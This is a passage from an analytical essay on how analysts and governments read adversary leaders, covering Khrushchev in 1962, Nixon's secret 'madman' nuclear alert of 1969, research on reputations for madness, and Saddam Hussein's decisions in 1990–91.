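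The Conversation places this exchange in the earlier debate over an air strike and links it to Kennedy's choice of a blockade. The White House recordings place it on 27 October, when the blockade was already in force. Kennedy then answered the first message and accepted its terms, while his brother Robert privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

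Soviet records support Thompson's reading of Khrushchev. Khrushchev had told the Presidium two days earlier that he wanted the same promise, and on 30 October he boasted to Novotný that "we wrenched the promise out of the Americans". But Thompson had an easier task than Kent's staff, because he had a letter in which Khrushchev stated his terms. His reading also explains only part of the settlement, because Kennedy gave up the missiles in Turkey too.

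In a 2003 documentary, McNamara said the general lesson he drew from the episode was to empathize with the enemy and try to "look at ourselves through their eyes". He took the idea of "realistic empathy" from the psychologist Ralph White, who used the term to mean much the same as what others call cognitive empathy. White thought governments were especially likely to miss an opponent's wish for peace, fear of attack and understandable anger. Kent's staff had noticed the fear of attack but gave less thought to how American missiles on the Soviet border looked from Moscow.

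Kent endorsed much the same rule as McNamara and still got Khrushchev wrong, so endorsing the rule is not enough. Smith recommends that analysts write down their assumptions and check them. In 1962 they might have asked how well Moscow understood American feeling about Castro, and Washington might then have explained that feeling to Soviet leaders. But the message would probably have had to reach Khrushchev before May to change his mind. The missiles were already arriving when Kennedy gave his public warnings in September.

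### Can emotion predict a decision?

Some scholars think analysts need to model emotion directly. In *Emotional Choices* (2018), the political scientist Robin Markwica argues that fear, anger, hope, pride and humiliation shape how leaders respond to threats. He applies this theory to Khrushchev in 1962 and Saddam Hussein in 1990–91. After many governments failed to foresee Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay on unpredictable dictators suggested that studying Khrushchev's emotions might have helped analysts better predict what he would do in Cuba.

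The same essay acknowledges a serious difficulty. Fear can make one leader flee and another push forward, and an emotion can affect the same person differently at different times. Fear of losing Cuba, for example, helped persuade Khrushchev to send the missiles, and fear of nuclear war helped persuade him to remove them. An analyst who knew only that he was afraid could have explained either decision afterwards, but could not have predicted either one. A theory of emotion can forecast decisions only if it specifies in advance which fear will be stronger and what the leader will do about it.

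An expected-utility explanation has the same weakness if the analyst chooses the leader's goals and beliefs after the event, but evidence about the leader's emotions can help to identify them beforehand. If the missiles in Turkey humiliated Khrushchev, doing nothing was worth less to him than an American would have supposed. Thompson used this kind of knowledge when he correctly forecast that Khrushchev, who could act impulsively and regret it later, would want a way out.

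One success by a man who knew Khrushchev personally does not establish a general theory. Markwica's cases don't either, because they have the same selection problem as Ghaemi's. A proper test would give some analysts evidence about a leader's emotions, withhold it from others, and compare the accuracy of their forecasts over many decisions.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also advises analysts to list the mistakes an adversary might make, plan a response to each, and watch for signs that he is about to make one. This advice does not depend on any theory of emotion. In September 1962 it would have meant sending a plane over western Cuba.

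## Nixon's attempt to seem mad, 1969, and whether a reputation for madness helps

In 1962 American analysts misjudged Khrushchev because they thought he was too sensible to put missiles in Cuba. Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, wanted foreign governments to be less sure of what he would do. He hoped that if the Soviet Union and North Vietnam thought he might lose control of himself, they would let him end the Vietnam War on terms favorable to the United States. That October he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, probably for this purpose. The alert had no visible effect on Moscow or Hanoi, and later research has found only limited evidence that a reputation for madness helps a leader.

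### Why a sane leader might want to look mad

A threat works only if the target believes the leader might carry it out. Carrying out some threats would do the leader far more harm than good, and a nuclear attack on the ally of another nuclear power is the extreme case. Opponents who think he weighs consequences normally will conclude that he is bluffing. If they think he ignores consequences or weighs them strangely, they can't be so sure.

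Suppose a leader demands a concession that would mean a loss of 30 for his target, and threatens an attack that would mean a loss of 100. The target is better off giving in if it thinks the chance of an attack after a refusal is above 0.3. If the attack would also ruin the leader, a target that thinks he is sane might put that chance at 0.05 and refuse. If it thinks he is unstable and puts the chance at 0.4, its expected loss from refusing is 40, so it gives in. The leader then gets his concession without fighting, even if he never meant to attack.

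Opponents can fear a leader without thinking he is insane. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott accept that carrying out a nuclear threat is irrational for a leader who expects massive retaliation, but argue that a leader acting on emotion or bias might do it anyway. If they are right, every leader's nuclear threats already have some credibility, and pretending to be mad adds less to it.

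### From Machiavelli to Nixon

In the early sixteenth century, Niccolò Machiavelli wrote in his *Discourses on Livy* that it can be wise to feign madness at the right time. His example was Lucius Junius Brutus, who played the fool so that the king of Rome would not fear him, and later helped drive the king out. Brutus wanted to look harmless, so his pretence was almost the opposite of Nixon's.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, set out the modern theory in 1959, when he was an economist studying nuclear strategy. In a lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness", he argued that a blackmailer does better if he looks "convincingly mad". A leader can do this by seeming unpredictable or by seeming to have abnormal preferences, such as seeing little harm in war or accepting nothing short of total victory. A leader with abnormal preferences can still act rationally to get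 what he wants, and an opponent who knows what that is can predict him.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, also argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a reputation for being rational and cool-headed does not always help. He called this a paradox of deterrence.

Nixon had a more direct model in Dwight Eisenhower, whom he had served as vice president. Eisenhower believed he had ended the Korean War in 1953 by threatening China with nuclear weapons. After he told this story to President Johnson in 1965, State Department officials searched the files and found no record of so specific a threat, only vaguer warnings that someone might have read that way (Burr and Kimball 2015). Burr and Kimball, historians of the 1969 alert, think other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong.

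The name "madman theory" comes from a memoir by H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. Haldeman recalled Nixon saying that his aides would let the North Vietnamese know that he was obsessed with communism, that "we can't restrain him when he is angry", and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. According to Haldeman, Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

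Haldeman published this years later, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But Burr and Kimball found a record from August 1972 that supports the gist of his account. In it, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think he might be crazy and might go much further.

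### The alert of October 1969

Nixon thought the Soviet Union could make North Vietnam compromise because, as he told the French president, the Soviets supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons. In March 1969 Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum proposing to make the Soviets worry that the United States was losing patience and "may get out of control".

The administration made several threats that year. The navy practised laying mines in the Philippines to make Hanoi expect it to mine and close the port of Haiphong. In July Nixon sent a warning through a French intermediary that if the peace talks had produced no solution by 1 November, he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force". On 27 September Nixon telephoned Kissinger, as they had arranged, during Kissinger's meeting with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Nixon wanted Dobrynin to know that the train had left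 the station and was heading down the tracks.

The deadline had a real plan behind it, which officials called Duck Hook, to bomb and mine North Vietnam from early November. A planning paper in September included nuclear strikes on mountain passes and railway lines. Nixon dropped the plan in October. He worried about how opponents of the war, who were about to hold huge demonstrations, would react to an attack. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, had also warned him that the military's version could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days without a decisive result. Burr and Kimball conclude that Nixon ordered the nuclear alert as a substitute.

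The White House asked for actions that would convince the Soviet Union that the United States was getting ready for any eventuality around 1 November. In *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the command that ran the nuclear bombers to take measures that were "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening. Burr and Kimball reconstruct what followed in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002) and in their later work.

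| October 1969 | What American forces did |
|---|---|
| 13 | Nuclear bombers stopped training flights, and more of them stood ready on the ground |
| 18 | Bombers resumed flying |
| 20 | A destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship bound for Haiphong |
| 25 | Bombers stopped training flights again |
| 27–30 | Bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew a circuit over eastern Alaska |
| 30 | The alert ended |

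The navy also sent ships on manoeuvres from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan and kept as many missile submarines at sea as it could. The historian Jeremi Suri writes in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* that 18 B-52 bombers set out on 27 October and that their crews flew for 18 hours without rest.

On 17 October Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Soviet leaders were supposed to notice the alert, connect it with the November deadline, and press Hanoi to compromise before Nixon did something drastic.

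The State Department's official historians, however, could not settle on an explanation for the 1969 alert even with full access to the classified record, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Nixon might instead have wanted to deter the Soviet Union from attacking China's nuclear facilities. The two countries were fighting over their border, and American intelligence had reports that Moscow was considering a strike. Kissinger did not discuss the alert in his memoirs, but he wrote that the United States had raised its profile somewhat to show that it was not indifferent to those threats.

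The evidence for the Vietnam explanation is stronger. Haldeman's diary entry, written at the time of the alert, mentions North Vietnam, and the White House's request mentioned the date of Nixon's ultimatum. Nixon may have had China in mind as well. Historians cannot be sure what the alert meant even with the American files, so Soviet officers watching ships and radio traffic had little chance of working it out.

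### What Moscow concluded

American officials looked hard for a reaction. On 20 October Laird's staff wanted to know whether Soviet or North Vietnamese sources were detecting the tests, according to briefing papers that the State Department later described. Two days later General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that the Soviet navy had noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden. But on 27 October the CIA found no sign of "acute concern" among the Soviets, and no mention of the alert in Soviet or Chinese media or diplomacy. Censors have removed much of the intelligence from the released documents, so Soviet forces may have seen more than we know.

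Burr and Kimball have found no evidence in Soviet sources, including officials' memoirs, that Moscow knew about the alert. The alert did not change Soviet policy on Vietnam or North Vietnam's position at the talks.

Kissinger briefly thought the pressure was working. When Dobrynin asked to see the president, Kissinger told Haldeman that this might be the "big break" on Vietnam. Nixon and Dobrynin met on 20 October. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nixon complained that Dobrynin had only repeated tired slogans the North Vietnamese had used six months earlier. He called the humiliation of a defeat absolutely unacceptable, and said that the Soviet leaders were tough and courageous, but so was he. These remarks conveyed determination but gave no hint of madness.

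By then Nixon already had a reputation in Moscow. Kissinger's *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969* (1969) records that Dobrynin praised the administration's "deliberateness and precision" and said he had reported this to his government. He also said the Soviet Union preferred careful planners because they were more predictable. Dobrynin may have been flattering his hosts, but this is the only direct evidence here of what the Soviets were hearing about Nixon's character, and it is the opposite of what the madman theory required. In *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, an essay for Lawfare, the political scientists Talmadge and Seitz (2025) argue that a leader acquires his reputation early, and that foreign observers are unlikely to believe a later performance unless he consistently behaves erratically and disregards costs.

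The alert was even less convincing because it was designed to avoid alarming anyone, and a leader who had lost control of himself would not take such care. Nixon also hid it from the American public, so he could abandon it without embarrassment, and Soviet leaders had no reason to think he had committed himself to anything. His deadline then passed without an attack. If Soviet leaders had connected the alert with his ultimatum, they now had evidence that he was bluffing.

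The alert also carried risks. The Pentagon had already scheduled a worldwide exercise in which commanders would practise sending orders to use nuclear weapons. An intelligence official warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message while they could see real forces going on alert. Kissinger refused to postpone the alert, so Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

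According to Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), some commanders resisted or ignored the president's orders, and others carried them out more vigorously than he had asked. Nobody had told them the purpose of the operation. Wheeler himself wrote to Laird on 6 November that it was hard to measure success because "the objectives of the test are unknown". Sagan and Suri judge the operation both ineffective and dangerous, "the worst of all worlds".

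Nixon's attempt to seem mad was a fairly ordinary miscalculation. He wanted Soviet help and believed that threats could get it, so he made them. His main evidence was the story about Korea, which he had heard from Eisenhower, under whom he had served, and had no special reason to doubt. When the threats of 1969 failed, he gave up on a quick settlement and turned to withdrawing American troops slowly while building up the South Vietnamese army.

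### Telling an act from the real thing

An observer cannot tell from a leader's rages and wild threats alone whether he is unstable or pretending, because a good pretender acts as an unstable leader would.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new leader is unstable, and that an unstable leader has a 90% chance of making wild threats. If a calculating leader has only a 5% chance of making them, such threats raise the observer's estimate that the leader is unstable from 10% to about 67%. But if calculating leaders have heard of the madman theory and have a 60% chance of making wild threats to seem mad, the estimate rises only to about 14%. The more widely leaders know and use the strategy, the less observers learn from such threats. The threats are even easier to discount when a leader openly praises unpredictability, as Donald Trump has.

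Private records can show whether a leader was mad or only pretending, as Kissinger's remark about the chips does for Nixon, but they usually appear decades too late. Until then, observers have to look at whether the leader calms down when his army or his own position is in danger, as someone who is only pretending should. In October 1969 Nixon cancelled the bombing after his defence secretary listed its drawbacks, which an unstable man might not have done. But Soviet leaders could not see him make that decision, and they could not tell a cancelled attack from one he had never planned.

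A government that believes a leader is mad when he is only pretending may resort to force too soon, as with any leader wrongly called mad. A government may also assume that a leader who really is mad is pretending, and so ignore a threat that he will carry out.

### McManus's test

The political scientist Roseanne McManus tested whether leaders with a reputation for madness do better in disputes. In an early version of this research, *Trump’s foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a “Madman” advantage* (2017), McManus, Gerard and colleagues searched news reports from 1986 to 2005 for leaders described as crazy, insane, irrational, unpredictable or erratic. They counted how often each leader was described this way, then called the top 20 percent "really mad" and those described this way less often "slightly mad". These labels measure reputation, which is what the theory is about, rather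 than mental health.

The researchers then compared the leaders' records in militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They took account of each leader's history of conflict and how often the press called him tough. Really mad leaders started more disputes than others and were also targets more often. Slightly mad leaders were also targets more often, but did not start significantly more disputes.

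When a sane leader started a dispute, the target had a 57 percent chance of answering with a threat or force of its own, compared with 43 percent when the leader was really mad. This gives the madman theory some support, since opponents seem more willing to let a mad leader's provocation pass. But they are apparently much less willing to give him what he wants, since really mad leaders who started disputes were about two-thirds less likely to win than sane or slightly mad ones. Winning meant that the other side yielded or the situation changed in the leader's favour.

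In *Crazy like a Fox?*, McManus (2021) ran what she describes as the first test of the theory on a large number of cases. She again used news reports to measure reputations, and defined perceived madness as a departure from normal preferences or decision-making that makes a leader more likely to use force. She examined its effect on general deterrence, which means discouraging others from starting a dispute, and on crisis bargaining, which means getting one's way once a dispute has begun. She found that perceived madness harmed general deterrence. It sometimes harmed crisis bargaining too, but could help under certain conditions.

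Her explanation is a commitment problem, like the one Fearon found between declining and rising states. A leader who makes a threat also promises to leave the other side alone if it gives in, and madness makes the threat more believable but the promise less believable.

In the example above, the target would lose 30 by giving in and 100 if attacked. If the leader might attack even after the target gives in, the target should give in only if refusing raises the chance of an attack by more than 0.3.

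| Reputation | Chance of attack if target refuses | Chance of attack if target yields | Difference | Target's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | Refuse |
| Slightly mad | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Yield |
| Very mad | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Refuse |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a little madness could help a leader where a lot would not. The target fears the very mad leader most of the three but still refuses him, because giving in would not make it safe enough. The target may even prefer to strike first. In her talk *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2025) says that the problem is worst for leaders with a very strong reputation for madness.

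The kind of madness matters as well as the amount. In separate work published in 2019, McManus distinguished leaders who seem extreme about one issue from those who seem extreme by nature. The first kind is more likely to succeed, because opponents can believe he will stop once he gets what he wants. Hitler benefited from this in 1938, when Chamberlain thought him reckless about the Sudetenland but not about much else. He lost that reputation when he occupied Prague in March 1939, and Britain then promised to defend Poland.

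Latham (2026), a political scientist writing for a general audience, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks the strategy of seeming mad suited the rigid rules of the Cold War, but that volatility without clear objectives and visible limits no longer works.

News reports are an imperfect guide to what governments believe. Journalists may call a leader crazy when foreign ministries, with better information, think he is cunning. They may also call him crazy because he keeps starting fights, and the statistical controls can remove only part of that effect. McManus and her colleagues also note that some of these leaders may really be unstable. An unstable leader is likely to make strategic errors, so he might lose disputes because of those errors rather than his reputation. And if a leader's reputation for madness frightens a neighbour into giving way before an open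 dispute begins, the data on disputes will not include his success.

### Experiments and nonaggression pacts

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems. Researchers describe a hypothetical crisis to people, vary one detail at random, and compare the answers. If two versions differ only in whether the foreign leader seems mad, any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from that.

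Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five such experiments and found clearer support for the theory than most earlier research had. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. But it also hurt him significantly at home, where people disliked having such a leader, and Schwartz thinks this may cancel out part of the gain.

Nixon's case suggests how that might happen. He feared a backlash against escalation, so he made his nuclear signal in secret, and the secrecy helped weaken it. A leader who acts mad in public might be more convincing abroad, but he would also frighten his own voters.

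The experiments cannot show how often a real leader would gain these advantages. Participants learn from the scenario that the leader seems mad, whereas Nixon had trouble persuading anyone that he was. They also have no intelligence service or advisers, and nothing happens to them if they choose wrongly. A short scenario also leaves out the years governments have to respond to an erratic leader by arming or finding allies. I therefore trust the experiments more on whether perceived madness can make a threat more believable, and McManus's data more on whether the leader ends up better off.

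Some governments respond to a leader's reputation for madness by seeking a treaty. A 2025 article in *Foreign Policy Analysis* combined McManus's measure with a database of alliance treaties to study nonaggression pacts, in which states promise not to use force against each other. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were more likely to enter such pacts, but a moderate reputation made no such difference. The effect was weaker when the other state was far away or had more allies to protect it, as we would expect if the other state signed out of fear.

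A state may sign a non-aggression pact with a leader it thinks mad, even though his promise should be worth little. A pact requires far fewer resources than an alliance or a larger army, and even a doubtful promise may gain time. Poland signed one with Hitler in 1934 and sought British protection in 1939. For the leader, a pact can ease his isolation. If he keeps the peace with some neighbours, others may also conclude that he is extreme only about certain issues, which is the reputation that helps most in a crisis.

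The finding does not show that a reputation for madness helps a leader. A nonaggression pact binds both sides, at least on paper, and the neighbour need not concede anything else. It is also hard to separate fear of a leader's madness from fear of his aggression statistically, since the same leaders tend to be known for both. Saudi Arabia signed a pact with Iraq in 1989, when many people already thought Saddam Hussein was dangerous, and he invaded Kuwait the following year.

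## Saddam Hussein, 1990–1991: the "madman of the Middle East"

Saddam Hussein, who had ruled Iraq since 1979, invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. He kept his army there while the United States assembled a coalition of 33 nations against him, and he lost the war that followed in early 1991. Western commentators called him "the madman of the Middle East". A psychiatrist who had spent two decades profiling leaders for the American government told Congress they were wrong, and much of what Saddam said in private supports the psychiatrist's view.

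Analysts can test the charge that Saddam was mad unusually well because he recorded many of his meetings. After invading Iraq in 2003, American forces captured millions of pages of state records and more than 200 hours of recordings. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) contains translated extracts. The transcripts have many inaudible gaps, and the editors could not always tell who was speaking. But Saddam was talking to his own ministers, and he had less reason to bluff them than to bluff Washington.

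### The decision to seize Kuwait

Iraq came out of its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 owing about $80 billion. Saudi Arabia forgave or restructured its loans, but Kuwait used its own as leverage in older disputes. Kuwait also pumped more oil than its quota allowed, which pushed the price down. By Iraq's reckoning, each one-dollar drop in the price of a barrel cost it $1 billion a year, and its oil industry was too run-down to make up the loss by pumping more. *Rethinking the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait* describes oil revenue as the one bright spot in the Iraqi economy until prices came under pressure in early 1990.

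The usual explanation is that Saddam invaded to cancel his debts, take Kuwait's oil and gain a better outlet to the sea. In *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, the historian Chardell (2023) thinks this leaves out what Saddam feared. In February 1990 Saddam told other Arab leaders that Soviet decline would leave the United States dominant for about five years, until Japan and Europe restored a balance. He warned that Israel might start a war with American support in the meantime. Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Saddam was receiving intelligence reports that it was preparing to strike again. By the summer he had concluded that Kuwait was overproducing oil on purpose, to weaken Iraq before the Israeli attack.

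Saddam's deputy, Izzat al-Duri, spoke of a "Zionist-Imperialist-Kuwaiti conspiracy" at a private meeting in July 1990. That alone is weak evidence that Iraq's leaders believed in one, because the meeting was about how to present Iraq's complaints to the Arab League, and al-Duri may have been rehearsing the public case. But Saddam had talked in much the same way in November 1986, after learning that the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran while supposedly helping Iraq. That deception gave his suspicion of the United States some basis. He then extended it to Kuwait's oil policy, which Kuwait's own interest in revenue could explain.

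Debt and fear of a plot both made peace look worse to Saddam. In the terms of the worked example, they lowered the value of leaving things alone, so he needed a smaller chance of success for an attack to seem worthwhile. But one part of his theory, that American dominance would last only five years, was a reason to wait, unless he doubted that his government could survive that long.

A week before the invasion, April Glaspie, the American ambassador, told Saddam that the United States took "no position" on his dispute with Kuwait. Critics later called this a green light. Post and Baram (2002), in *Saddam is Iraq*, point out that Saddam contradicted himself. He complained that the Americans had given him a free hand, but he also insisted that they were plotting to destroy him, in which case he should have suspected a trap. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied the captured records, found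 his view of the United States "consistently and virulently hostile". *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War* quotes them to argue that American policy affected his calculations much less than people had assumed.

Glaspie's words therefore probably did not persuade Saddam that Washington was friendly. A clear threat of war might have deterred him, since even hostile leaders can weigh costs, but he did not receive one. He was wrong to believe that he could take Kuwait without a major war, but the belief was not absurd in July 1990.

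Saddam did little to test it. The historian Amatzia Baram, in remarks for the Washington Institute, says Saddam told his leadership council about the invasion only four hours before troops crossed the border. At the July meeting, one official had suggested a surprise seizure of oil wells near the frontier, followed by talks. Another had warned that the world would regard Iraq as the aggressor if it acted before explaining itself. A limited seizure would have brought in less money, but it might not have united so many governments against him.

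Iraq could pay its debts by conquering all of Kuwait only if it could sell the oil, and the United Nations imposed an embargo on 6 August. The next day Saddam was still delighted. "Our brain was worthless in this matter; it was God who guided us", he told his colleagues. He thought the Americans could do nothing except bomb, and challenged his listeners to name one time an aircraft had "settled any situation".

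That same day Saddam asked each official at the table what Kuwait's future should be, and wanted the answer "in just one word". Some favoured self-rule. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, wanted at least a year's delay before full unity. Saddam ordered immediate union, which Iraq announced on 8 August. After that, withdrawing would mean giving up land he had told Iraqis was part of their own country.

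### Staying when the coalition gathered

By October 1990 the United States had 210,000 troops in the region and was preparing to send 100,000 more. Saddam told his ministers that the chances of war and of a negotiated settlement were about "50/50". He also said that his intelligence services were to bring him only news, and that he had forbidden them to analyse American intentions because "that is my specialty".

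The discussion that followed was badly informed. Aziz thought President George H. W. Bush might attack just before the November elections to help his party in Congress, or wait, because a president who sent corpses home at Christmas would be "skinned alive". Taha Yasin Ramadan, a senior official, mistakenly thought Bush was a candidate that year. Saddam asked whether Bush might postpone the vote.

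Saddam also had a reason to fear retreat. On 6 October he told the Soviet envoy Yevgeny Primakov that he could not claim American pressure had taken him by surprise, because Iraqis knew their government had already evacuated cities in expectation of a nuclear attack. If he withdrew now, they would ask why he had invaded at all.

Some invented numbers show how his estimate of the odds could decide the matter. Score keeping both power and Kuwait at 100, keeping power without Kuwait at 60, and losing power at 0. If withdrawing under threat carried a 30 percent risk of overthrow, it was worth 42 to him. If he stayed and no attack came, he would score 100. If an attack came, he would lose Kuwait and have an even chance of keeping power, which is worth 30. When the chance of an attack is *a*, staying is worth

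100(1 − *a*) + 30*a* = 100 − 70*a*,

which is better than 42 as long as *a* is below about 0.83. At 50/50, staying is worth 65 and he should stay. Once an attack is certain, he should leave.

On 9 January 1991 James Baker, the American secretary of state, met Aziz in Geneva and showed him a letter from Bush. Aziz refused to take it to Baghdad, but Post and Baram are sure that he passed on what it said. They write that Saddam was still inclined to think the Americans would not attack, which they call wishful thinking. But the recordings show that in the same weeks he was dispersing his forces, planning to set oil wells on fire and discussing whether to shelter ships in Iran. Woods and colleagues conclude that he expected military action soon. Preparing for war while hoping it would not come would make sense if he thought war was as likely as not, so he probably underestimated the risk and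 was too slow to revise his estimate.

The coalition began bombing on 17 January. In mid-February Iraq made a conditional offer to withdraw, and on 22 February it accepted a Soviet plan to leave Kuwait City within four days and the rest of the country within three weeks. Iraq wanted an end to sanctions in return. Bush doubted that Saddam was acting in good faith, because Iraqi troops were destroying Kuwait's oil wells, and demanded that Iraq give up its claims faster and more completely.

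Saddam revised his position before the ground war, but only after five weeks of bombing had wrecked his air force, his navy and much of his command system. The coalition's ground forces attacked on 24 February. When an official asked about moving units that day, Saddam replied that the choice was to hold firm or withdraw completely, and added, "As long as it remains 50/50, we will stay there." His army collapsed, and the coalition stopped fighting after 100 hours.

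### Why Iraq did not use chemical weapons

Iraq had fired more than 100,000 chemical munitions at Iranians and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, so many people expected it to use chemical weapons again. It launched Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, but armed them with conventional explosives.

The most common explanation for why Saddam didn't use chemical or biological weapons is that he feared a nuclear reply. In the letter that Baker brought to Geneva, Bush warned that "you and your country will pay a terrible price" for using them. Aziz told UN officials in 1995 that Iraq had understood this as a nuclear threat and held back because of it. But Aziz had a motive to make Iraq look easy to deter. Bush had also threatened Iraq over terrorism and the burning of Kuwait's oil wells, and Saddam burned the wells anyway.

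The private discussions support more than one explanation. In November 1990 Aziz objected that talking about chemical weapons would "give them an excuse for a nuclear attack". Saddam answered, "We will strike them with everything." At the end of December Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had directed chemical attacks on the Kurds, argued against putting chemicals in Kuwait's sewers because he thought rain would dilute them and they might harm Iraqis at sea. He did not mention American retaliation. In January Saddam said that Iraq would use unconventional warheads on Israel only "in return for the warheads they use". "Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War", in *The National Interest*, also quotes him as reserving chemical warheads for a "great necessity".

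Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested a range of explanations against the captured records and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. That conclusion may understate the role of deterrence. Iraqi leaders rehearsed evacuating Baghdad, and *Iraq versus the United States* describes these preparations as a hedge in case they misjudged what would provoke a nuclear strike, which suggests they were weighing the threat. But they may also have feared a nuclear attack whatever they did, which would have given them less reason for restraint.

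Practical obstacles could be enough to explain why Saddam did not use chemical weapons on the battlefield, since coalition soldiers had protective equipment and coalition aircraft controlled the sky. They explain less about Israel, where even an inaccurate chemical missile would have caused panic. Saddam's own rule about necessity fits better there, because the coalition never marched on Baghdad and the emergency he was saving the weapons for did not arise during the war. American investigators later concluded that his forces did use nerve agent in March 1991, against Iraqi rebels who threatened his hold on power and could not retaliate in kind.

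Saddam had reasoned coldly about these weapons for years. In 1984 he told air force officers that threatening an enemy might achieve 60 percent of what they wanted and bombing him only 40, so it was better to keep threatening. The same year he ordered chemical strikes close enough to Iraq's own lines to harm soldiers who were not wearing masks, because he thought this would teach the others to wear theirs. He showed no concern for the men he would injure, but he had a specific purpose.

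### Jerrold Post's profile

Jerrold Post founded the CIA's centre for studying the personalities of foreign leaders. Its best-known work was a pair of profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat, which President Carter used to prepare for the 1978 Camp David talks between Israel and Egypt. Post had left the government for George Washington University by December 1990, when he presented his profile of Saddam to the House Armed Services Committee.

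Post (1990), in *Explaining Saddam*, wrote that the madman label was "not only inaccurate but is also dangerous", because it could mislead officials into thinking Saddam was unpredictable. Post saw no evidence of psychosis. In his view, Saddam was patient, did not act on impulse and used violence as a tool. He described Saddam as "a judicious political calculator" whose highest priority was to survive in power with his dignity intact.

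Like Langer with Hitler, Post had never examined Saddam, which raises the objection behind the Goldwater rule. He relied on speeches, biographical accounts and Saddam's record over 22 years at or near the top of Iraqi politics. The biographical material was the weakest. Post told Congress that in 1982 the health minister had suggested that Saddam step down temporarily to end the war with Iran, and that Saddam sent the minister's body back to his wife in pieces. By 2002 Post and Baram were attributing the detail about the body to "one story". They had also added an account of Saddam's infancy, in which a depressed mother rejected him and a stepfather abused him, leaving a "wounded self" that he covered with dreams of glory. Nobody can check how much those early years had to do with the invasion of Kuwait.

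Post diagnosed "malignant narcissism", a term from psychoanalysis that is not an official psychiatric diagnosis. He meant a combination of limitless ambition, lack of conscience, unrestrained aggression and a paranoid outlook. The label summarises Saddam's conduct more than it explains it, because Post inferred most of the traits from that conduct. As part of the diagnosis, Post also said that Saddam believed his own conspiracy theories and did not use them only as propaganda. This claim could be tested against later evidence, and the recordings support it.

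Post gave two reasons why Saddam, a calculating man, kept miscalculating. Saddam knew little of the world outside the Arab countries. His only long experience of foreigners was with Soviet military advisers, and he had reportedly made one short trip to France. He had also surrounded himself with flatterers who were afraid to contradict him. The October discussion of American elections suggests that these were separate problems. Aziz and Ramadan argued with each other in front of Saddam, and Ramadan got the elections wrong because he did not know how they worked, not out of fear.

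Post forecast that Saddam could reverse himself if he saw he had miscalculated. He had done so before. In 1975 he had given Iran half of a disputed waterway so that it would stop arming Kurdish rebels. He tore up the agreement and invaded Iran in 1980, then offered a ceasefire in 1982 when the war went badly. In August 1990, two weeks after seizing Kuwait, he conceded the waterway to Iran again to free his troops. Post thought he would leave Kuwait too, but only if he faced a credible threat of force and could keep his power and reputation.

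| Post's forecast, December 1990 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saddam would go on exploiting his foreign hostages | He released them that month |
| He could reverse course over Kuwait | He let the January deadline pass, then offered to withdraw in February |
| He did not want to be a martyr | He accepted the ceasefire terms and kept power until 2003 |
| If cornered, he might use any weapon he had | He burned oil wells but fired no chemical warheads at the coalition |

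The forecast about survival was the best of these. It mattered because Primakov thought Saddam might prefer death to surrender. The forecast about Kuwait is harder to score because Post attached conditions to it, so anyone could explain a refusal to withdraw by saying Saddam had not seen a dignified way out.

A week into the bombing, the Los Angeles Times' *Perspective on Saddam Hussein* repeated much of Post's wording but reached a firmer conclusion. It argued that Arab crowds had cheered Saddam as a hero, and that he had become so intoxicated by their acclaim that he "will not yield". Three weeks later he was offering terms. The same personality profile had supported forecasts both that he could bend and that he would not, so the prediction depended mostly on how the writer read the situation.

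### Scoring a leader's words

Some psychologists try to reduce this freedom of interpretation by counting features of what leaders say. Researchers have applied four such methods to Saddam.

| Method | What researchers count |
|---|---|
| Operational code | How often the leader describes himself and others as cooperative or hostile |
| Leadership trait analysis | Word choices taken as signs of seven traits, including distrust and need for power |
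| Motive imagery | References to achievement, friendship and power per thousand words |
| Integrative complexity | How many sides of a question the leader recognises, and whether he connects them, on a scale of 1 to 7 |

A statement that Kuwait is simply a tool of Iraq's enemies would score 1 for integrative complexity. It would score about 3 if the speaker added that Kuwait's rulers might have their own reasons to fear Iraq, because that recognizes two points of view. To reach 5, the speaker would need to explain how each side's fear increased the other's.

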